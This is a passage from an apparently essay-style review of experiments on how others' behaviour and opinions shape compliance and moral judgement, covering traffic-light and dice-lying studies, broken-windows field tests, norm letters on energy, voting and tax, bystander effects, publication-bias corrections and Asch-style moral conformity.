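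The actual rate in the basic task was 55 to 70 percent. The difference is partly because participants in that task learned nothing about one another and could go on believing that 60 percent wait, so the fall from 46 to 38 percent never began. Much of the rest is probably due to the method. People who answered the conditional questions saw exactly what each choice would pay, and drawing attention to the money had already lowered compliance in the basic task.

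The estimate also depends on the sample. Only 159 people answered the questions about others' conduct. When Gächter and colleagues pool them with a second group, compliance ranges from 36 to 60 percent, and by the same calculation it would settle near 47 percent. In the experiment with visible peers, compliance ranged from 57 to 81 percent. If we take these as the rates when no peers wait and when all do, compliance would settle at about 75 percent.

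So I don't put much trust in any particular resting point. The slopes are more consistent, at 0.34, 0.30 and 0.24. With slopes this shallow, a burst of violations loses most of its effect each time people respond to it, and compliance returns to roughly where it was.

Cooperation collapses in the public goods game mainly because hardly anyone contributes when nobody else does, so nothing stops the decline. The slope is also steeper than at the traffic light, but that difference matters less. About a quarter of people wait at the light even when nobody else does, which gives the conditional followers a reason to wait too. In general, if a share *a* complies when nobody else does, and each further point of compliance adds *b* points, the rate settles at *a*/(1 − *b*). When *b* is 0.34, raising *a* by 10 points raises the final rate by about 15, because the additional unconditional followers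 lead others to comply.

Fitting a straight line also rules out tipping points from the start. A group can have two stable states, one in which most people comply and one in which few do, only if compliance rises faster than belief over some range. This can happen if many people have similar thresholds. An average over strangers with widely scattered thresholds would not show it, but it might still occur in a particular office or village.

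The calculation leaves out disapproval and punishment, which may well change along with conduct. Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2020), in *Conditional punishment*, ran a game with 999 participants who could pay to punish a partner for free riding. Some punished more severely when cooperation was more common in a separate group whose choices did not affect their earnings. On average, these people assigned 1.6 deduction points when almost nobody in that group cooperated and 6.3 when almost everybody did. If people who enforce real norms behave like this, punishment would weaken as fewer people comply, and compliance would fall further than the line predicts.

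### Are bad examples stronger than good ones?

The peer experiment suggests that bad examples influence people more than good ones, since rule-breakers lowered compliance a great deal and obedient peers hardly raised it. Some of this asymmetry follows from what people expected beforehand. If they expected 60 percent of others to wait, seeing everybody wait raises that belief by at most 40 points, while seeing everybody go lowers it by up to 60. The line above would then predict a gain in compliance of about 14 points and a loss of about 21. The actual loss was 22 points, but the gain was only about 4, so good examples had less effect than predicted even after allowing for prior expectations. One possible reason is that 77 percent were already waiting, and many of the others may have been people who never wait.

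Results from a different task suggest the opposite. *Crime as Conditional Rule Violation* (Engel, 2021) describes an earlier experiment by Engel and Pieter Desmet in which participants earned money for every slider they moved to the middle of a line, and an arbitrary rule limited how many they should move. Learning that only one of six group members had followed the rule did not make people more likely to break it, but learning that many had followed it made them more likely to comply. This effect was strongest among people who had shown little inclination to follow the rule when alone.

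Engel then told 178 new participants how many group members had *broken* the rule. This time, the more violators participants heard about, the more likely they were to break the rule and the further they exceeded the limit. He also asked people to imagine everyday violations. Other people's conduct mattered most for speeding, less for tax evasion and not at all for littering, though he measured only what people said they would do.

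These results may mean that people move towards the behaviour they see, so an example's effect depends on how far it is from what they already do. Where most people already comply, good examples can change little and bad ones can change a lot. Good examples have more effect where compliance is low. Wording may also matter, since "five in a hundred cheat on their taxes" draws more attention to the cheats than "95 in a hundred pay honestly".

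In all these experiments the examples came from anonymous strangers, so the figures leave out any favouritism towards one's own group.

### Lies that nobody sees

Others can see a pedestrian cross on red, but most lies and tax evasion stay hidden, so people have to guess how common they are and may guess too high or too low. The sociologist Heinrich Popitz argued that ignorance can protect a norm, because people would break it more often if they knew how often others did. By the same reasoning, people who overestimate how many others cheat should behave better once they learn the actual rate.

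Rauhut (2013), in *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, tested both halves of this argument. He put 240 people in groups of ten. In each period they rolled a die twelve times in private and reported the results. One roll per period counted for payment, and it paid the reported number in Swiss francs, except that a six paid nothing. Participants reported more than four fives in twelve rolls on average, compared with the two expected from honest reporting.

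Some groups learned after each period what their members had reported, and others did not. Taking everyone together, this information made no significant difference. But the average concealed two opposite movements. Among people who underestimated the others' claims, those without information reported about 3.3 fives per period and those with it about 4.6. Among people who overestimated them, the number was 7.6 without information and 4.2 with it. Rauhut converts these figures into shares of liars by subtracting the fives that honest people would roll:

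| | Without information | With information |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated others' claims | 12.7% | 25.6% |
| Overestimated others' claims | 56.3% | 21.8% |

The two informed groups ended up close together, as one would expect if people adjust to what they learn. However, I think the effect is smaller than the table suggests. Rauhut assigned the information at random, but he sorted people into underestimators and overestimators again in each period, according to what they believed at the time. Someone who lies often and assumes that everyone else does too will stay an overestimator if he never sees the true figures. Once he has seen them, his next guess will be near the truth and may fall on either side of it. The informed overestimators are therefore a different mix of people from the uninformed ones, and part of the gap between them comes from the sorting. Comparing people by what they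 believed before anyone received information would avoid this problem.

The direction of the effect is still credible, and it agrees with the Saudi experiment, where the true figure mainly affected the men who had guessed too low. It also means that predicting what publishing the true rate of cheating will do requires knowing both the rate and what people believed beforehand. If a tax authority announces that 10 percent of people cheat, conduct may improve in a town where people thought the figure was 30 percent and worsen in one where they thought it was 2 percent.

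### When cheating takes two

Rauhut's participants could lie on their own, but some cheating requires a partner, such as a colleague who signs a false expense claim. Gross and De Dreu (2020) studied this kind of cheating in *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*. They first measured how readily people follow a pointless rule by asking them to put 30 balls in a bucket that paid 5 cents per ball when another bucket paid 10. They called those above the median "high rule-followers" and the rest "low rule-followers".

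About two weeks later, the participants returned and rolled dice in pairs. One person rolled in private and reported a number. The partner saw the report, then rolled in private and reported a number too. If the two reports matched, the pair shared that many euros, and otherwise they got nothing. Honest pairs would match about 17 percent of the time. Pairs of high rule-followers reported a match in 37 percent of rounds, and pairs of low rule-followers in 58 percent. Mixed pairs reported a match in 42 percent, which is closer to the rate for high rule-followers.

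In a further experiment, 168 people played in groups of four and changed partners every round. Only the good example spread. Groups of four low rule-followers reported matches in 64 percent of rounds, compared with 50 percent for groups with three low rule-followers and one high one. A single low rule-follower had no visible effect on three high ones, as these groups reported matches in 38 percent of rounds, compared with 37 percent for groups of four high rule-followers.

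Some of that 14-point drop comes from the mix of pairs. In a group with one high rule-follower, half of all pairs include that person. If nobody influenced anybody, and mixed pairs reported matches at a rate halfway between those of the two types, the group would still have reported matches in only about 57 percent of rounds. So about half of the drop needs another explanation. Gross and De Dreu have some evidence that it was influence, because pairs of low rule-followers also reported fewer matches when their group included a high rule-follower. But there were few groups, and the overall drop is only just statistically significant.

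In the traffic-light experiments, by contrast, one rule-breaker was enough to lower compliance. Anyone can go through a red light alone, and seeing someone else do it makes it easier to excuse. I think the results differ mainly because nobody can produce a false match alone if the partner insists on reporting honestly. A low rule-follower who reports a six to a high rule-follower will usually earn nothing by it, and so has little reason to lie.

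But that cannot be the whole explanation. The person who reports second can always secure the money by copying the first number, whoever reported it. Yet low rule-followers copied less often, and so gave up money, when their partner was a high rule-follower. They knew nothing about their partner except what he had reported.

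## Checking the size of the effect outside the laboratory

In the traffic-light experiments, six rule-breakers lowered compliance by 22 percentage points. But the participants had little else to look at, and breaking the rule hurt nobody. On a real street, people may not notice what others do and may have stronger reasons of their own for acting as they do. Field experiments measure how much of the effect remains in those conditions.

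### Litter, graffiti and theft

In the parking garage where Cialdini and colleagues left handbills on windscreens, 11 percent of visitors littered when the floor was clean and 41 percent when it was dirty. The team also gave handbills to 358 visitors at an amusement park, just before they turned onto a path where between 0 and 16 other handbills had been left. When the path was clean, 18 percent dropped theirs, compared with 10 percent when one handbill was on the ground and about 40 percent when there were eight or more. The dip at one handbill fits the idea that a single piece of litter draws attention to how clean everything else is, but it could easily be chance.

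Litter may also invite more litter for a reason that has little to do with norms, which is that one more handbill does less damage on a dirty floor. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg avoided this problem in 2008 by showing people one kind of violation and counting another. Keizer (2010), in *The spreading of disorder*, describes their six field experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen:

| What people saw or heard | What the researchers counted | Orderly setting | Disorderly setting |
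|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti beside a sign forbidding it | Littering a flyer | 33% | 69% |
| Bicycles locked to a fence despite a sign | Using a forbidden entrance | 27% | 82% |
| Shopping trolleys that nobody had returned | Littering a flyer | 30% | 58% |
| Illegal firecrackers | Littering a flyer | 52% | 80% |
| Graffiti on a mailbox | Stealing an envelope with a visible €5 note | 13% | 27% |
| Litter around a mailbox | Stealing the same envelope | 13% | 25% |

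Keizer proposes that people usually want to act appropriately, but also want to save effort and gain money. Seeing that others did not bother to act appropriately weakens the first wish, so the other two guide their behaviour instead. If so, people can become more willing to steal without seeing a theft.

These effects are very large for such small changes in the surroundings, and there are good reasons to doubt them. Wicherts and Bakker (2014), in *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics*, object that other differences between the settings could have affected the results, that the observers had no scoring protocol and may have been biased, and that the original researchers ran many tests, some of them while still collecting data.

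The theft results are the most fragile. The percentages represent 9 thefts among 71 people in the orderly setting, 16 among 60 with graffiti and 18 among 72 with litter. Both comparisons use the same orderly group, so if those 71 people were unusually honest, both effects would be inflated. Keizer also reports the litter result as significant at P = 0.047, but the test statistic printed beside it, 3.545, gives a P value of about 0.06 on the usual test.

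*Disorder and Social Control* (Lanfear, Matsueda and Beach) reports a much larger experiment, which found no effect of disorder on theft. The researchers left a letter with a visible $5 bill near mailboxes in Seattle, with or without litter and a graffiti-covered board nearby, and recorded what 3,481 people did. In each condition, 28 people, or 1.6 percent, stole the letter. If disorder had doubled theft, as it did in Groningen, nearly 60 people would have stolen it in the disorderly condition. Disorder did reduce the share of people who posted the letter for its owner, from 10.4 to 7.6 percent. Many people who walked past may not have noticed the letter, which would lower all these percentages but would not explain why disorder reduced posting and left theft unchanged.

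Other replications fall in between. Lanfear's *Disorder in the Neighborhood* notes that researchers in several other European countries had replicated the Groningen study. Volker (2017) repeated and extended the experiments with 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods and found that the absolute effect of disorder was smaller than the original work suggested. So disorder plausibly makes people somewhat more careless and less helpful, but the evidence that it leads them to steal is weak.

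### Letters about what other people do

People can see from litter what others did, without being told. Most attempts to use norms in public policy instead rely on messages, and the best-known example is messages about household energy use. Saving energy is mostly a practical habit, though some people do it for moral reasons.

For *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), Schultz, Nolan and colleagues hung notes on the doors of 290 households in a Californian town. Each note gave the household's own electricity use and the neighbourhood average. Households above the average then cut their use by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, but households below it used 0.89 more. Other households below the average received the same figures with a hand-drawn smiling face, and their use rose by only 0.24, a change that could be due to chance.

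Some of the rise among low users may have been due to chance, since a household that happens to use very little in one fortnight will probably use more in the next, with or without a note. But this would have affected the households that received the smiling face just as much, so the difference between the two groups is better evidence than the rise itself. It suggests that frugal households felt free to use more once they saw the average, and that a sign of approval prevented this.

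Allcott (2011), in *Social Norms and Energy Conservation*, examined a similar programme at a much larger scale. Of about 600,000 American households, a random group received regular reports comparing their electricity use with their neighbours'. The reports reduced use by an average of 2 percent relative to households that received none, or 0.6 kilowatt-hours a day for a household using 30. The heaviest tenth of users saved 6.3 percent and the lightest tenth 0.3 percent, so the lightest users did not increase their consumption. The reports also rated low users favourably and gave tips on saving energy, so the 2 percent is not purely the effect of learning about neighbours' use.

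Voting is closer to a moral matter, since many people think of it as a duty. Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, sent one of four letters to about 80,000 households before a Michigan primary election and compared them with about 100,000 households that received nothing:

| Letter | Turnout | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | |
| A reminder that voting is a civic duty | 31.5% | +1.8 |
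| The same, with a notice that researchers would study turnout | 32.2% | +2.5 |
| The same reminder, with the household's own voting record | 34.5% | +4.8 |
| The same reminder, with the household's and the neighbours' records | 37.8% | +8.1 |

The last two letters promised an updated list after the election, and the last one promised to send it to the neighbours too. The 8 points therefore mainly measure how people respond when others will find out what they did. Learning how many neighbours vote can account for at most about 3 of those points, the difference between the last two letters' effects, and probably accounts for less.

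Paying tax that is already due is a clearer moral choice, because it sets a duty to others against the taxpayer's own money. For *The Behavioralist as Tax Collector* (2017), Hallsworth, List and colleagues added sentences to reminder letters for British taxpayers who had missed a deadline. Telling them that nine out of ten people pay on time raised the share who paid within 23 days by about 1 percentage point compared with the standard letter. When the letter also said that the recipient was in the small minority who had not yet paid, the increase was about 5 points. Some of these people may have paid later anyway without the added sentences.

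The tax result suggests that the figure alone has little effect, and that people respond more when they have to see themselves as the exception. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the norm, because a tax office letter that singles someone out may also sound like a threat.

### Pupils who take a public stand

People may pay more attention to those they see every day than to letters from an institution. Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2016) tested this in *Changing Climates of Conflict*, a study of 56 American middle schools with 24,191 pupils. They mapped each school's social network by asking every pupil whom they spent time with. In half of the schools, chosen at random, they then encouraged a small group of randomly chosen pupils to take a public stand against bullying and other conflict.

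Over the year, these schools recorded about 30 percent fewer disciplinary reports of conflict between pupils than the other schools. The reduction was larger where the group included more of the pupils others paid the most attention to. Since pupils were picked for the groups at random, this is fairly good evidence that the effect depends on who sets the example.

The outcome is a moral one because conflict hurts other pupils. But the programme did far more than inform pupils about a norm. It also included repeated meetings and campaigns that the pupils designed themselves. Disciplinary reports also depend on what teachers notice and decide to write down. A 30 percent reduction is a reasonable estimate of what a year-long campaign by classmates can achieve, but not of what a poster in the corridor can.

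### When other people do nothing

Bystanders who only watch also set an example. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students talk to one another over an intercom from separate rooms. One of the speakers, actually a recording, then seemed to have an epileptic seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85 percent of the students who believed that only they could hear it went for help, compared with 62 percent of those who believed that one other person was listening and 31 percent of those who believed that four others were.

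These students could not tell what the others were doing, so they were not imitating anyone. Darley and Latané proposed that each person feels less responsible because responsibility is spread over everyone present. In their other experiment from the same year, students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of those who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those who sat with two confederates who ignored it. The confederates' visible calm was misleading evidence that nothing was wrong.

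The person in trouble cares whether anybody helps, and that can become more likely even as each bystander becomes less likely to act. If each of n bystanders helps with probability p, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With the figures from the seizure experiment, this gives:

| Number of bystanders | Chance that a given person helps | Chance that somebody helps |
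|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

So the additional bystanders made each student much less likely to help, but would have left the victim about as safe as before. If a lone bystander is less reliable, the victim can gain from having more bystanders. Suppose someone helps half the time when alone and only 20 percent of the time in a group of five. The victim's chance of getting help then rises from 50 to 67 percent, since 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. It would fall below 50 percent only if each of the five helped less than about 13 percent of the time.

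This calculation fails when bystanders influence one another. In the smoke experiment, some groups consisted of three real participants. If each had been as likely to report the smoke as someone alone, and had decided independently, somebody would have reported it in 98 percent of groups. Somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups, because each participant saw two others doing nothing and was discouraged from acting.

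Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined results from more than 7,700 participants and found that other bystanders reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations on average. At that rate, someone who would help half the time when alone would help about 36 percent of the time with others present. If two such people decided independently, the victim would still have a 59 percent chance of getting help. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise them more easily.

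People in real conflicts seem more likely to get help than the early experiments suggested. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, sometimes with only a small act such as a calming gesture, and intervention was more likely when more bystanders were present. The study does not show what effect adding a stranger would have, because the footage cannot reliably show which bystanders were friends of the people fighting, and bystanders were not assigned at random. The findings do contradict the popular belief that a crowd usually just watches.

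People are much less willing to confront someone over a minor violation. In Seattle, Lanfear and colleagues had an assistant drop litter near a bin in front of passers-by 576 times. Somebody objected in 4.5 percent of the trials, both in clean surroundings and in dirty ones. Dirty surroundings seemed to make people less likely to quietly put the litter in the bin, with the rate falling from 5.9 to 3.5 percent, though this compares only 17 cases with 10. The British Psychological Society describes another study in which people directly challenged a litterer in nearly 8 percent of cases in clean surroundings and in under 3 percent in dirty ones. If the second result is right, disorder weakens a norm both by making violations look common and by making objections rarer.

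### What remains after correcting for publication bias

The experiments above are famous partly because they found an effect. To judge how much effect a typical norm message has, we also need the results of other experiments, including those that found none.

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. To compare effects on different outcomes, researchers often express each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary. Publication bias makes the combined average too high when journals prefer positive results or researchers leave disappointing ones unpublished. It affects small studies most, because a small study can reach statistical significance only if its estimated effect is large.

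*No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses 144 estimates and finds smaller average effects in larger studies. The average effect was 0.335 with fewer than 100 participants per condition, 0.137 with 100 to 500, and 0.028 with more than 500. One way to correct for the bias is to fit a line to this relationship and estimate the effect that a perfectly precise study would find. Hardaker and colleagues average over several such methods, giving more weight to those that predict the data better.

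The table shows what correction does to the averages, with positive values meaning a change in the desired direction:

| Evidence | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Norm messages on health, 89 trials | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Climate-related behaviour, all kinds of intervention, 144 estimates | 0.093 | 0.000 |
| Climate-related behaviour, social comparison only, 32 estimates | 0.077 | 0.008 |
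| Household energy, all kinds of intervention, 47 estimates | 0.094 | 0.005 |

The health figures come from Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues (2025), *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, which covers 85,759 people. Most of the outcomes are useful habits, such as eating vegetables or attending a screening, although vaccination and antibiotic prescribing also affect other people. The corrected estimate is 0.01, with a range of uncertainty from 0 to 0.09, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues conclude that the messages do not work. They also cite a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another, but as labelled, the printed value would favour an effect. It may be a misprint, so the estimate is safer to rely on.

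Few of the health trials measured whether the message had changed what people believed about others. A message that nobody read, or that repeated what people already knew, would have no effect even if norms mattered a great deal. The corrected average is therefore better evidence of how well the messages worked than of how much norms matter.

The correction is also uncertain. Small studies may find larger effects because, for example, their researchers visited people at home, while those running large studies sent a letter. A method that treats every difference between small and large studies as bias would correct too much. When Hardaker and colleagues leave out the methods that extrapolate from study size, the overall effect is 0.064, with a range from 0 to 0.177, and there is no clear evidence for or against an effect. The estimate for social comparison becomes 0.021. Whatever the method,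 little remains of the effect of norms on environmental behaviour. The researchers who first compiled these estimates also found no sign that benefits last once an intervention ends.

Charitable giving, a more clearly moral outcome, at first appears to be more strongly related to norms. *Social Norms and Charitable Giving* (Chapman, Spence and colleagues, 2026) combines 113 samples totalling 100,469 people and finds a correlation of 0.18 between norms and giving, or a d of about 0.37. But it found effects only in published research and in studies without preregistration, meaning that the researchers had not publicly fixed their plan in advance. This pattern would be expected if much of the correlation came from selective reporting. The analysis also includes norms that people already hold, so part of the correlation may arise because generous people assume that others are generous too.

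This does not undermine the evidence for effects on voting and energy use. Both experiments were so large that chance can hardly explain their results, and publication bias cannot create a difference within a randomised trial of that size. The average effect could be near zero even if norms matter in a few settings, because messages may change nothing in many others.

### What to assume in a new setting

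A forecaster needs the effect in percentage points rather than standard deviations. Suppose people's inclination to do something follows a bell curve, and everyone above a certain point on it acts. A d of 0.14 moves the curve up by 0.14 standard deviations. If 50 percent acted before, 55.6 percent act now, and if 10 percent acted before, 12.7 percent do. With the corrected value of 0.01, the gains shrink to 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points.

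A sensible starting assumption is that a single message about what strangers do raises compliance by about 1 percentage point when roughly half of people already comply. This is slightly above the corrected health estimate and close to the gain from the plainest tax letter. The range around it should be wide because, even after correction, the effects in the health trials vary between settings with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the true effects follow a bell curve, they would fall between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 7 in about two thirds of settings. The effects in the climate data vary much less, with a standard deviation of 0.04, or less than 2 points either way.

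The starting estimate of the effect should be higher when people see what others do on the spot than when they read about it. For the same minor act in the same place, such as littering where others have littered, 10 points is a cautious guess, well below the 30 points in the parking garage. For a different and more serious act, such as theft, the Seattle experiment supports assuming an effect near zero.

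Several things should raise the estimate:

- Other people will learn what the person did. This accounts for most of the 8-point rise in voting.
- The message shows people that they are the exception, as the most effective tax letter did.
- The example comes from people who matter to the person. Chapman and colleagues found stronger effects when the norm concerned friends and family, and in the schools it helped to include pupils whom others watched.
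- People currently underestimate how many others comply or approve, as did the Saudi husbands who responded to the true figure.

The estimate should be lower if people already overestimate compliance, since the truth may then discourage them, just as learning the average discouraged frugal households. It should also be lower if the evidence comes from small studies or from what people say they intend to do, if the change requires lasting effort, or if nearly everyone or hardly anyone already complies. Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, in *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, stress that the practical meaning of an effect size depends on the starting level of the behaviour. If an intervention doubles the odds that people save energy, the share who do so rises to 46 percent in a town that starts at 30 percent, but only to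 6 percent in a town that starts at 3 percent.

It is less clear whether telling people what others do (descriptive norms) works better than telling them what others approve of (injunctive norms). Melnyk, van Herpen and colleagues, in *The Mechanisms of Social Norms' Influence on Consumer Decision Making*, found across 297 studies that descriptive norms are more strongly linked to behaviour, and injunctive norms to intentions. Albarracín and colleagues also rank interventions on descriptive norms above those on injunctive norms, and both below material incentives and easier access. However, Chapman and colleagues found that injunctive norms are more strongly related to what people give to charity. Only 4 of the 89 health trials used purely injunctive messages, too few to settle the question. Until better evidence exists, a forecaster should not raise the estimate for either kind of message.

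## Predicting how other people's opinions change moral judgements

Letters telling people what strangers do typically change their conduct by about one percentage point. Strangers who state their opinions aloud, one after another, have far more effect on what the next person says, even when those opinions are plainly wrong. Psychologists first measured this effect by asking people to compare the lengths of lines, and later by asking them about killing and torture. It is harder to establish whether people also change their minds.

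### Lines on a card

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the original line-matching task, which Deutsch and Gerard borrowed. Seven to nine students said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one of them were secretly working for the experimenter, and in 12 of 18 rounds they chose the same wrong line. People who do the task alone make mistakes less than 1 percent of the time, but the 123 real participants went along with the group's mistake 36.8 percent of the time. About a quarter of them never did, while some did nearly every time.

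Participants gave the wrong answer 3.6 percent of the time with one opponent, 13.6 percent with two and 31.8 percent with three. Fifteen opponents had no more effect than three.

A single ally who answered truthfully cut participants' errors to a quarter of what they were without one. To test whether the ally had to confirm what the participant saw, Asch instructed a confederate to choose a line even further from the truth than the majority's. Errors still fell to 9 percent, so it was enough for someone else to disagree with the majority. But when a truthful ally joined the majority after six rounds, participants gave in about as often as people who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally left the room for an appointment instead.

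Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern with 210 participants, each facing five confederates. Participants answered wrongly 33 percent of the time, or 25 percent if they earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer. A franc is a small sum, so larger rewards might reduce errors further. The average across 44 earlier close replications was also 25 percent, though not because of payment.

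The same participants then answered five political questions aloud. The confederates answered yes to a given question in some sessions and no in others:

| Who should have more power or freedom? | Said yes after a group said yes | Said yes after a group said no |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government | 27% | 3% |
| Trade unions | 72% | 29% |
| The employers' association | 44% | 6% |
| Citizens | 81% | 33% |
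| Companies | 46% | 8% |

The average gap is 38 percentage points. Everyone heard a group before answering these questions, so the gap combines the effect of a group that says yes with the effect of a group that says no. Suppose that a share *b* of people would say yes if asked alone, and that a fraction *s* of those who disagree with a group switch to its answer. A group that says yes then raises the share to *b* + *s*(1 − *b*), and a group that says no lowers it to *b* − *sb*. The difference is *s*, whatever *b* is. So if both groups were equally persuasive, 38 percent of the people who disagreed with the group switched, slightly more than with the lines. The shift from what people would have said alone is smaller, and would be 19 points in either direction on a question that divides people evenly.

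### Sacrificing one person to save others

Most experiments on moral opinions use sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming or killing one person would save several others. Accepting the sacrifice because of its results is a consequentialist answer, which many psychologists call "utilitarian", and refusing because killing is forbidden whatever the results is a deontological one.

*A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) summarises a 2013 experiment by Kundu and Cummins in which 33 students answered moral dilemmas in a group of confederates, as in Asch's experiment. The students conformed strongly, but a sample of 33 gives only a rough idea of how strongly.

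Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2023), in *Online Moral Conformity*, used the same approach on video calls with 120 adults. Half of them answered alone. The others always spoke last, after four confederates who had agreed on an answer:

| Is it acceptable to... | Group's answer | Said yes alone | Said yes in the group | Share of opponents who switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop a colleague from letting a coma patient die for his organs? | No | 70% | 60% | 14% |
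| stop a colleague from torturing a suspect to find stolen paintings? | No | 77% | 63% | 18% |
| shoot a dying sailor so that the crew has enough air? | No | 68% | 57% | 16% |
| break the arm of a terrorist's son to prevent a bombing? | No | 78% | 62% | 21% |
| stop a waiter from serving a murderous president a fatal dish? | Yes | 60% | 68% | 20% |
| end a patient's dialysis, which kills her, to spare two others nausea? | Yes | 5% | 23% | 19% |
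| let a daughter be sexually exploited so that the family can eat? | Yes | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| kill a healthy patient to save five others with his organs? | Yes | 0% | 15% | 15% |

The last column divides each shift by the share of people who disagreed with the group when alone. Only four of the eight shifts are statistically significant (the bombing and the last three), and with about 60 people on each side, chance could have produced more variation than the column shows. Still, roughly one in six people who would have disagreed with the group seem to have gone along with it, whether opinion was closely divided or nearly unanimous.

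Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues expected more conformity than Asch found, because moral dilemmas are more complex and subjective than the length of a line. By this measure, they found about half as much as Asch did. Video may weaken the pressure to conform, or people may hold on to moral views more firmly than to judgements of length. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because nobody answered face to face.

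People also respond to opinions that they only read about. In *An Experimental Analysis of Moral Conformity*, Fedorov (2024) counts an experiment by Kelly and colleagues (2017) among the first on moral conformity online. Participants read about a family who ate their dead dog, or about passengers who sacrificed an injured man to save a sinking lifeboat. Some were told that 58 earlier participants (65 for the lifeboat) had found this condemnable, and others that the same number had found it acceptable. Participants then rated the act anonymously from 0 (completely acceptable) to 10 (completely condemnable). Those who had read about condemnation gave average ratings of 7.1 for the family and 6.1 for the passengers, compared with 5.8 and 4.8 for those who had read about acceptance. None of these ratings differed significantly from those of people who had seen no figure. The figures were also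 weak evidence of a majority, because participants did not know how many people had answered in total.

### Does refusing to kill persuade more than accepting it?

Bostyn and Roets (2017), in *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, gave participants ten sacrificial dilemmas with invented percentages for how others had answered. Some participants saw a majority that accepted the sacrifice, and others saw a majority that refused it. In both the first study (91 participants) and the second (392), people conformed strongly to majorities that refused and hardly at all to majorities that accepted.

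The proposed explanation is that people trust someone more if he refuses to sacrifice others. If so, they may treat a majority that refuses as a better guide, or they may want to appear equally trustworthy themselves. Someone who sides with a majority in favour of killing risks looking cold, however large that majority is.

If people want to look trustworthy, the difference should be largest when others can see and hear them. It was absent on the video calls, where groups that refused to do harm changed the minds of about 19 percent of their opponents and groups that accepted harm changed the minds of about 17 percent. These figures sort the dilemmas by what each group's answer would mean for the victim. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues instead appear to count every yes as utilitarian and every no as deontological. This is hard to defend because it labels a group opposed to stopping a torturer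 as deontological. Refusing groups have no advantage under their labels either.

The other version of the explanation requires people to trust those who refuse. Earlier research consistently found that they do, but *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) challenges this as a general rule. Even where this trust exists, researchers would still have to show that it causes people to conform.

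Fedorov's experiments in Russia cast doubt on the asymmetry itself, since the first two found the reverse of what Bostyn and Roets had found. In these two, 72 and 130 participants answered dilemmas on an online form. For twelve of the dilemmas, the form reported that 75 to 85 percent of people had agreed on one answer. Majorities that accepted the sacrifice raised the number of accepting answers by 1.08 out of 12. Majorities that refused it lowered the number by only 0.31, which could be due to chance.

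Fedorov suspects that participants' initial answers explain his result. The typical participant accepted the sacrifice in 4 of the 12 dilemmas, so an accepting majority had eight answers to change and a refusing majority only four. If about 13.5 percent of opposing answers switch in either direction, accepting majorities should add 1.08 acceptances and refusing majorities should remove 0.54. The observed decrease of 0.31 is well within the margin of error of that prediction.

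In a third experiment with 143 people, Fedorov therefore set each majority against the answer that most people gave when they saw no figures. Both kinds of majority now had about the same effect. Each roughly doubled the odds that a participant would lean further towards the majority's side than someone who had seen no figures. Some of this effect could have arisen by chance, because the dilemmas were chosen using the control group's own answers. But another 50 people who answered without seeing any figures matched the control group, so chance is unlikely to explain the effect.

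None of this explains why Bostyn and Roets found the opposite. Fedorov points out that they used no neutral dilemmas, so some participants saw ten majorities in a row in favour of sacrifice and may have become suspicious. He also notes that most participants in their first study were women, who give more deontological answers on average. But then fewer participants would be left for a majority against sacrifice to persuade, so this helps explain the result only if these participants were also unusually firm in refusing.

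Another possibility is that people who accept sacrifices are easier to sway. In *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory had people rate decisions in dilemmas before and after seeing other people's ratings. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are utilitarians more conformist?* (2022), they report that participants with utilitarian inclinations conformed more, and more often. These are the people a majority that refuses the sacrifice puts pressure on, so it would convert more of its opponents than an accepting majority would, even if people trusted both equally.

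A dissertation by Wolff provides some further support for the asymmetry. Deontological advice on nine sacrificial dilemmas increased deontological choices, while utilitarian advice had little effect, whether the advice came from a person or an AI system. For a new case, the safest assumption is that both kinds of majority convert a similar share of the people who disagree with them, so the shift will be larger where more people disagree at the start.

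### When moral views resist

Lisciandra and colleagues' *Conformorality* (2013) compared judgements about violations of moral rules, social conventions and standards of decency. The 97 students in the main study conformed on all three, but least on moral rules, and their moral judgements were also the most stable over time. According to Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, people in this research conformed when confederates answered aloud but not when they read the confederates' answers on a screen. Later experiments found effects of written figures, so these effects are probably real but smaller, and easy to miss with a modest sample.

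It makes sense that other people's opinions change judgements about conventions more easily than judgements about harm. Local opinion is excellent evidence of whether it is rude to arrive without a gift, because this depends on what people there think. But whether it is wrong to hit someone depends mostly on how it affects the victim, which other people's opinions can't change.

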